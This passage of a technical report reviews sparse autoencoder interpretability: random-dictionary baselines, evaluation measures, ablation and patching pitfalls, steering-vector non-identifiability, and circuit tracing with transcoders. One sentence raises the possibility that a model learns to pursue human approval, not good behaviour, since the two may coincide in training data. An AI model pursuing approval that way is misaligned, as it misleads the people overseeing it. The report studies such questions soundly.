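The Soft-Frozen Decoder, the baseline with the best label and RAVEL scores, can learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of 0.02. Training can therefore raise a latent's cosine with a feature from about 0.02 to 0.6 while keeping its cosine with the starting point at 0.8.

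Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted region around any of the random starting directions. This is correct, but it only rules out a close match. When they tightened the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95, which still allows an alignment of about 0.31, the RAVEL average fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. So even slight freedom to adjust the directions is enough for fairly high scores.

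They allowed some movement because, in one ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. They suspect that much of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments to a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

Both baselines with a restricted decoder still have a fully trainable encoder. Chanin's shuffled decoder showed that the label score and sparse probing depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. High scores for these baselines therefore show that the encoder learned something, and it is unsurprising that restricting the decoder hardly affected them. The Frozen Encoder is the better test for these two measures. It did worse on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its latents had a label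 score above 0.7.

Makelov and colleagues got a clearer result from a similar control. When they froze an SAE's decoder at its random starting values, edits made with the SAE became significantly worse. Their test allows only two latents to change, whereas the mask in RAVEL can select any number. The strict limit probably makes the difference visible, because a large group of random directions can jointly represent a country even if no single latent does.

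Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomise the language model instead of the SAE. As mentioned earlier, the overall label scores were similar to those for trained models, though Lamsiyah and colleagues report this only for several of the settings. A likely reason is that a random transformer still turns each word into its own distinctive vector, so an SAE can find a latent for "snake", and the label "the word snake" will predict well when that latent activates. A good label score therefore shows that a latent follows some pattern in the text, but not that the model computes anything with that pattern.

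### Weak measures or weak dictionaries

These results could mean that the measures fail to recognise good dictionaries or that the dictionaries really are poor. There is evidence for both.

The case against the measures is better supported than the case against SAEs. A score can't show that a dictionary is good if it stays the same when every decoder direction is wrong, falls during training, or ranks a perfect dictionary below trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

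The synthetic tests are evidence against the dictionaries because they compare latents directly with the true features. How far the results apply to language models is harder to judge. The data in the frequency test was crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs had one active latent for every 14. The results may also depend on training settings. On SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues had an average best cosine with the true features of 0.31 to 0.50. Chanin's SAEs, trained on the same synthetic model with its recommended settings, mostly scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The two groups calculated their averages differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suspect that the settings matter.

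SAEs do learn something. Completely random weights did clearly worse on every measure Chanin tried, and trained SAEs beat the partly random ones in most comparisons. But the margins are small, and the usual way of reporting scores hides them. For example, a label score of 0.90 is less impressive given that a dictionary tied to random directions gets 0.87.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings, and reporting the difference on each measure. This takes several times as much compute, which is practical for a dictionary of 70,000 latents but perhaps not for one of 16 million. For large dictionaries, a fully random SAE with the same L0 can serve as a minimum baseline. It takes much less compute because it needs no training apart from setting a threshold.

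### Latents that look separate until someone steers with them

Most of these measures assess one concept or a pair at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several together, including sentiment, subject area, tense, and active or passive voice. They found that a latent typically responded to only one of these concepts (high disentanglement, in DCI terms), but that each concept was spread over many latents (low completeness).

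Steering one latent, however, often affected many of the concepts, even in idealised settings and with almost no interaction effects. A code can therefore pass tests that only read its latents without meeting the interventional definition of disentanglement.

One way this can happen is that an SAE reads and writes along different directions, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example. Suppose positive sentiment adds (1, 0) to the activation and past tense adds (0, 1). A latent whose encoder direction is (1, 0) responds to sentiment but not to tense. If its decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), then raising the latent by 5 adds 4 units of sentiment and 3 of past tense. Sparse probing would give this latent a perfect score for sentiment. To find the fault, a researcher has to steer with the latent and measure tense and every other property that should stay the same.

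## Testing whether the model uses a latent

A latent can predict a property perfectly even if the model never uses the latent. For example, a latent that is active whenever a user mentions weapons would predict refusals well, because the model refuses most questions about weapons. But the refusals might depend on something else the model computes from the same words. To test whether the model uses the latent, a researcher has to change it while the model runs.

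In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort such questions with a "ladder" of three rungs that they take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. For refusal, the rungs are:

- *Association.* Does the latent correlate with refusal? If so, one can read refusal from this layer, but the layer need not be where the model decides to refuse.
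- *Intervention.* Does changing the latent change how often the model refuses? If so, the edit works on the prompts tested. It may still fail on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), and the latent need not be the model's usual refusal mechanism.
- *Counterfactual.* A particular jailbreak succeeded. Would the model have refused that same prompt if the latent had been stronger? A yes applies to that one run.

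Training an SAE and labelling its latents give only evidence of association, although people often describe the results in causal terms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit, because a researcher can run the model on the same prompt with and without the edit. It is harder to know which property the edit changed.

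### Ablation, clamping and interchange

All the usual interventions start the same way. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes the activation into latents $z$, changes one or more of them to get $z'$, puts the edited activation back and lets the model continue. They differ in the new value:

- *Ablation* sets the latent to zero, to test whether the output depends on it. Most latents are zero on most tokens, so this is a natural value. For a dense latent, such as one that tracks position in the text, zero may be unusual, and the latent's average is a better choice.
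- *Clamping* holds the latent at a chosen value whatever the text, to test whether it can produce the behaviour.
- *Interchange* copies the latent's value from a run on another prompt, as RAVEL does with groups of latents. If the two prompts differ in one property, the output should change as if that property had changed.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

The simplest way to apply an edit is to decode $z'$ and pass the result on. But this also removes everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If $D$ is the dictionary, $b$ the learned centre and $e$ the reconstruction error, the original activation is

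$$h = b + Dz + e.$$

To change only the latents, one decodes $z'$ and adds the error back, which gives $h' = b + Dz' + e$. Substituting $e = h - b - Dz$ gives the edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Ablating a single latent with direction $d_i$ replaces $h$ with $h - z_i d_i$, and clamping it to a value $c$ replaces $h$ with $h + (c - z_i)d_i$. Interchange is clamping with $c$ set to the latent's value on the other prompt.

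An example shows how much the error can matter. Two latents have directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the centre is zero. The activation is (2, 1, 0.5), so the latents have values 2 and 1, and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). Later layers compute a refusal score, which is the first coordinate plus 0.2 times the second plus 4 times the third.

| Activation passed on | Value | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
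| Original | (2, 1, 0.5) | 4.2 |
| Reconstruction with no edit | (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 |
| Latent 2 ablated, error dropped | (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
| Latent 2 ablated, error kept | (2, 0, 0.5) | 4.0 |

Latent 2 contributes 0.2 to the score, but dropping the error and comparing the result with the original would make its contribution look like 2.2, because reconstruction damage adds 2.0. Damage this large is realistic, given how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when it ran on reconstructed activations.

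Another solution is to use the reconstruction in both runs and compare the second row with the third, which also gives 0.2. The two solutions agree here because the score is a weighted sum. In a real model, the later layers are non-linear, so a latent may have a different effect on the reconstruction than on the original activation. Keeping the error is therefore better for questions about the unmodified model. However, the error may contain part of the property, and ablating a "refusal" latent would leave that part in place.

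### Controls

Even with the error kept, a change in the output can have several explanations. Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls that test for them.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Null edit, with $z' = z$ | The procedure itself changes the output |
| Random direction of the same length | Any push of this size would have the same effect |
| Values that occur in real text | The effect exists only at strengths the model never produces |
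| Measuring properties that should stay the same | The edit damages the model in general |

If the reconstruction error is kept, a null edit returns the original activation exactly, so any change in the output means there is a bug. The random direction is scaled to the length of the edit, which is the change in the latent multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. For example, changing a latent by 5 when its decoder direction has length 2 moves the activation as far as changing it by 10 when the direction has length 1. An edit can still be unrealistic when each latent has a realistic value, because that combination of values may never occur.

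A stricter version of the random control removes other latents instead of a random direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used it on Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, ablated them together at the last token of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error. For comparison, they ablated 20 other sets of the same size whose latents were about as frequent and as strong. They used only examples that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. With a TopK SAE, they got these results:

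| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy with matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the word that followed a pattern earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label assigned to a pair of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about made-up categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the chosen latents reduced performance more than ablating the matched ones for all four tasks and all three SAE designs tested. The control was most useful where the effect was small. With a ReLU SAE, ablating the five latents chosen for the first task reduced performance by 4.3 percentage points, but ablating the matched sets reduced it by 1.7, so over a third of the drop was not specific to the chosen latents. The results apply to each group as a whole, and some latents in a group may contribute nothing.

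### An edit that works by an unused route

An edit can pass these controls and still mislead. The three-coordinate example at the start of the report, in which an edit created a new route to the output, comes from an argument that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) make in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They study patching, a form of interchange that copies only the part of an activation that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1:

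$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The argument needs only two coordinates. The first tracks a concept, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it has the same value for both prompts. Prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so this layer contributes 0 to the output in both cases. If the model answers A and B differently, the difference comes from elsewhere in the model.

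Now let $v$ be the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with A's activation is 0.71 and with B's is −0.71, a difference of 1.41. Multiplying $v$ by this difference gives (1, 1), and adding that to B's activation, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, and the output changes.

| Direction copied from A into B | B's activation afterwards | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
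| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Other diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Copying one direction within the activation has an effect even though copying the whole activation does not. Anyone who patches a direction can check for this mismatch. The table is also consistent with another description, in which both diagonals carry the concept and their effects cancel.

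This illusion can arise in many ways in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. These neurons typically outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream four to one, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the "Mary and John" task. They searched an MLP layer for the direction with the right effect on the output and found one that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

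Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. For example, a layer might have two neurons that are both 1 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B, with an output equal to the first minus the second. It seems natural to say that both neurons encode the concept that distinguishes the prompts, and that the first raises the output while the second lowers it. But the first neuron's direction, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The output ignores (1, 1), and the two prompts don't differ along (1, −1), so patching the first neuron fits the definition of an illusion. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

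Makelov and colleagues accept that real models may contain signals that cancel. But their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model has such a direction, and they find it implausible that all of these layers carry the concept twice only to cancel it out. This seems right, but the disagreement matters little when the goal is to find where the model's answer came from. In both examples, the layer as a whole contributes nothing to the difference between the two prompts, so an effective patch there does not show where that difference comes from.

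### When ablation finds nothing

Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup behaviour, in which later parts of a model that are normally dormant become active when a researcher ablates an earlier part.

For example, suppose a latent contributes 3 to the score of the correct answer. A later attention head normally contributes nothing, but it contributes 2.5 if the latent's signal is missing. Ablating the latent then lowers the score from 3 to 2.5, so the latent's effect appears to be only 0.5. If the researcher holds the attention head's output at its value from the unedited run, the score falls to 0, which shows the latent's full effect of 3.

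Even without backup, ablation can miss a latent the model uses if the model has a second route to the same answer. So if ablating a "deception" latent leaves a deceptive answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that latent. Ablating latents in groups would reveal the second route, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A token with 40 active latents has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

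### Latents that detect and latents that drive

Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this is a poor guide to what the latent does to the output. They use the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to estimate which tokens the direction would make more likely. From the 20 highest-ranked tokens, they calculate two scores:

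- The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among the 20.
- The *output score* measures how likely one of the 20 becomes when they greatly strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

The output score takes the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and calculates

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

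with and without the edit. The score is the difference. In practice it is almost the same as the token's new probability. The factor in brackets is far below 1 only for tokens near the bottom of the ranking, and their probability is negligible anyway.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It responded to the word "primary", but strengthening it moderately had no visible effect on the text. Strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

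The pattern held across 2,600 latents from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and few latents scored high on both. To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many of the 20 tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing the same number of latents at random did not raise the average.

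Part of this result follows from the definitions, since the output score and the steering test both count the same 20 tokens. The improvement on a separate steering benchmark, covered later, is better evidence. The output score also measures what a latent can do more than what it normally does, because computing it involves raising the latent by ten times the value of the most active latent on the prompt, far outside the normal range. And it can't detect a latent that works through later layers without directly promoting particular tokens. In the middle layers, both scores were low. A latent for an abstract property such as deception might well have low scores too, so a low output score is not a reason to discard it.

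Correlation with a behaviour is also an unreliable guide to which latents steer it best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the latents most correlated with the target behaviour did not give the best steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, even when their correlations were lower. Splitting may explain this, in which case a researcher should steer with the whole group of latents.

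### One latent with different effects

A latent that affects the output may affect it differently in each text. Its decoder direction is fixed, so ablating it always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues measured this by ablating a latent in up to 64 contexts, recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and averaging the cosine between the changes in different contexts. For this measurement, the runs with and without ablation both used the reconstruction. The average cosine is 1 if all the changes point the same way, and close to 0 if ablation lowers the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

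The latents for copying, labelling, rule completion and translation rarely had one consistent effect. Of 239 cases (counting a latent separately for each task and SAE design), the latent's effects formed a single direction in three and a space of a few dimensions in three more. The effects were diffuse in 74 cases and fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for in the other 159. Inconsistent effects make sense for a latent that helps to copy a word, because the word it should make more likely changes with the prompt.

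Latents related to a city's country were somewhat more regular. Depending on the SAE design, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had low-dimensional effects. Only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single direction.

These figures come from one layer of one small model, and they depend on the thresholds that define each pattern. The selection of latents for the country task was also loose. For the ReLU SAE, it included 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, many of which probably matter little. Still, a latent can have a large effect on each prompt but an average effect close to zero across many prompts, so anyone who reports an average should also report how much the effect varies.

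### The right direction but no activity

A latent can have the right direction for a feature and still never activate when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint, studies this problem, mostly on a tiny artificial network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network's activations, matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction, and tested whether that latent was active when the feature was present. With $K = 4$, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of the matching latents were never active in 500 samples containing the feature. With $K = 13$, this was true of three of 18 matches.

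The abstract gives a much larger figure, up to 77%, which is 17 of the 22 nearest latents in an earlier run with $K = 13$. SAEs with this setting had recovered only about 11% of the features on average, so most of the 17 probably weren't close enough to count as matches. In the later run, the same setting recovered 18 of 22. Because the results vary so much between runs, the mechanism is more informative than the percentages.

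All five inactive matches occurred because the network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, as in the layouts Elhage and colleagues found, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. The latent for features 1 and 8 was active on every sample with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because an ordinary latent can't be negative. It still counted as a match for feature 8 because Bal's similarity measure ignores the sign of the cosine. Taking the sign into account would have excluded all five matches, so they reveal a flaw in the measure more than in the SAEs.

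However, the same latents were good for steering. Ablating the latent had no effect on feature 8, but setting it to a negative value changed feature 8's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs on average. Bal therefore separates *read-inert* latents, which are inactive when the feature is present, from *write-inert* latents, which don't change the feature's output when set. A read-inert latent is useless in a monitor but may work for steering.

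Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 hand-written concepts, lowering the cosine required for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matched latents was inactive when its concept was present, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. Ablating one of these latents typically changed the scores of its own concept's tokens only 1.6 times as much as those of other concepts' tokens, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3. One latent was the closest latent to eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

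The problem also affects comparisons between training runs. Ablating a latent removes $z_i d_i$ from each activation, so two latents have the same effect only if they agree in direction, in when they are active and in how strongly. Let $c$ be the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their values across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the lengths of these two lists of values. If the directions have length 1, the squared difference between what the two ablations remove, as a share of what the first removes, is

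$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

If two latents have identical directions and equal strength, but a $\rho$ of 0.4, this is 1.2, so the difference is larger than the removed part. In a vision model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested pairs of latents with identical decoder directions but altered activity. None passed a test of whether their ablations had matching effects. Researchers usually report a similarity between dictionaries that is based on $c$ alone, so it can't show that an ablation result will carry over to another run.

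### Different vectors with the same effect

If adding a vector to the activations makes a model more polite, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's politeness direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many other vectors would have the same effect. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the output scores $o$ approximately linearly:

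$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha Jv.$$

The matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the second coordinate, then (0, 1) and (3, 1) steer equally well, although the cosine between them is only 0.32.

The proof requires that such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more than the activation has dimensions, so some directions may have very small effects but none exactly zero effect. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Sun and colleagues found nullspace latents that the model seems to use to regulate its confidence, so a latent that appears to have no effect may still have one.

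Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They computed a steering vector for each trait from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and compared the resulting texts. The average difference in the trait was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten combinations of trait and model averaged between 0.24 and 0.29, above that threshold.

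This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Random directions usually have little effect, so adding one to a steering vector should change little. A more striking comparison is with a vector computed a second way, as the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors might share the component that affects the output, but their effects would also be similar if neither changed sentiment much. Comparing each vector with no steering would distinguish the two explanations.

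Even if these experiments are inconclusive, behaviour alone can't show which direction the model uses. Also testing the direction as a detector rules out some alternatives. In the example above, (3, 1) steers as well as (0, 1), but its reading depends mostly on the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output.

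## Tracing how latents act on one another

Ablating a latent and measuring only the output can show that the latent affects the output, but not how. Suppose three latents are active when a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb: "weapons", "harmful request" and "refusal". Ablating any of them makes refusals rarer. They might form a chain, in which "weapons" activates "harmful request", which activates "refusal", or each might affect the output separately. To find out, a researcher has to ablate "weapons" and check whether "harmful request" is still active. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a claim about a circuit specifies which latents depend on which, so researchers need to test those dependencies.

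Researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph, with latents as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. Testing every possible edge by ablation is impractical because 1,000 active latents form about 500,000 pairs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, discard the small ones and test some of the rest by intervention.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. They treated the latents and the reconstruction errors as steps in the model's computation, so any latent or error vector, at any token, could be a node in a circuit. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance, and including them shows how much of a behaviour the latents fail to explain.

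To find the nodes behind a behaviour, they compare two texts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. Here it is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first text with $a$ set to its value from the second:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\text{first text, with } a = a_{\text{second}}) - m(\text{first text}).$$

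Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for each node. Attribution patching approximates it by multiplying the gradient by the difference in value:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. For example, let $p$ be a "plural subject" latent, $s$ a "singular subject" latent and $e$ a one-dimensional error, with

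$$m = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 0.5) - 2s + 0.5e.$$

| Node | Value for "teacher" | Value for "teachers" | True effect | Gradient estimate | With ten gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| $s$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $e$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient estimate is exact for $s$ and $e$ but misses $p$, the most important node. At $p = 0$ the ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of saturation as a known weakness of gradient methods and integrated gradients as one remedy. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two values. With ten points from 0.2 to 2, eight lie above the threshold, so the average gradient for $p$ is 2.4 and the estimate is 4.8.

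Marks and colleagues found that the single gradient estimated effects accurately for most nodes but underestimated them in the earliest layers, so they used the average. They then removed every node whose estimated effect was below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the example keeps $p$ and $s$. They estimated and pruned the edges in a similar way.

### Testing the pruned graph

If the graph explains the behaviour, the model should still show it when every node outside the graph is fixed at its average value. Marks and colleagues measure this with

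$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average result with only the graph's nodes intact, $m(M)$ is the full model's and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node averaged. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether the graph reproduces the behaviour, which is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness. They also calculate it for everything outside the graph. If that score is close to 0, the behaviour fails without the graph.

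On four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE graph explained most of the model's performance, while a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, because each error node is a whole vector that can contain a great deal of information. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model. Ablating only a few SAE nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

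The graph that they interpreted by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a score of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also notes this gap between the circuits people score and the ones they interpret. The interpretation of the 86 nodes is sensible. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the managers ends, and the information about number moves to that point, making the right verb form more likely.

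### Removing latents that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues used these circuits to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. Their method, SHIFT, is the one from which the spurious correlation removal benchmark derives. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They then:

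1. computed a circuit for the classifier's decisions, which contained 67 latents;
2. inspected the texts that activated each latent and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession;
3. ablated those 55;
4. optionally, trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
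|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the gender bias, since the classifier's predictions matched gender close to half the time, as expected from a classifier that ignores gender. The classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no balanced labels. The neurons in the circuit were so hard to interpret that the researchers gave up judging them by hand.

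The experiment supports the earlier argument that a dictionary can help where labels are missing. Marks and colleagues mention that human approval and good behaviour might coincide throughout a model's training data, in which case no one could tell from the data which one the model had learned to pursue. However, gender is an easy cue to spot. The method would fail if the unwanted cue were in the reconstruction error, or if the person inspecting the latents mistook it for a relevant one.

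### Transcoders

SAEs make it awkward to trace an effect through an MLP layer. If one latent describes the layer's input and another its output, the effect of the first on the second passes through thousands of non-linear neurons and changes with the text. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It computes sparse latents from the layer's input and uses them to predict the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP layer's input-output behaviour, with SAEs, which learn to reconstruct an activation.

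One transcoder's latents act directly on another's through fixed weights. Suppose a latent in an early layer has a decoder direction of (1, 0) and one in a later layer has an encoder direction of (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these directions is 0.6, so whenever the early latent has a value of 2, it directly adds 1.2 to the later latent's input through the residual stream, regardless of the text. The early latent can also act indirectly through attention layers or other latents, and those effects depend on the text.

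Models often repeat the same feature over many layers, which fills a graph with near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} z^{k},$$

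where $z^k$ contains the latents that read at layer $k$. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, and the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model substitutes transcoder latents for every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer model, using 10 million latents. Its most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. This test was harder than ordinary text because it excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7%, with 30 million latents and 235 active per token.

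A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add the replacement's error back at every layer and token, and freeze both the attention patterns (which tokens each attention head takes information from) and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

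With those parts frozen, each latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. An error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error, and the latent gets 75% of its own input from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error.

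- The *replacement score* is the share of influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the prompt, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
- The *completeness score* averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8 = 0.78.

For one representative prompt, using cross-layer transcoders instead of ordinary ones raised the graph's score for complete paths from 0.37 to 0.61, and its other score only from 0.78 to 0.80.

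Graphs of even short prompts can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, typically a tenth of the total. One graph still had 55 nodes after pruning, and its completeness score was 0.70. People then manually group latents with similar roles, because no automatic method worked well enough.

### Tracing 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of endings, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Latents on the other path give a rough estimate of 92 for the sum, and the two paths together favour 95.

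Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of each group of latents in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" group suppressed the whole last-digit path and left most of the size path intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the "ends in 9" group gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. These results are good evidence for two separate paths, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one is disrupted.

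These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, reversing a latent almost certainly changes the latents it directly feeds, because that effect follows from the weights. Only later effects, such as the change in the answer, are informative. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Researchers had difficulty labelling latents even in arithmetic where, unlike with refusals, they could plot each latent's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From ordinary text examples alone, they had mislabelled the latent for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5".

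### The same output by a different mechanism

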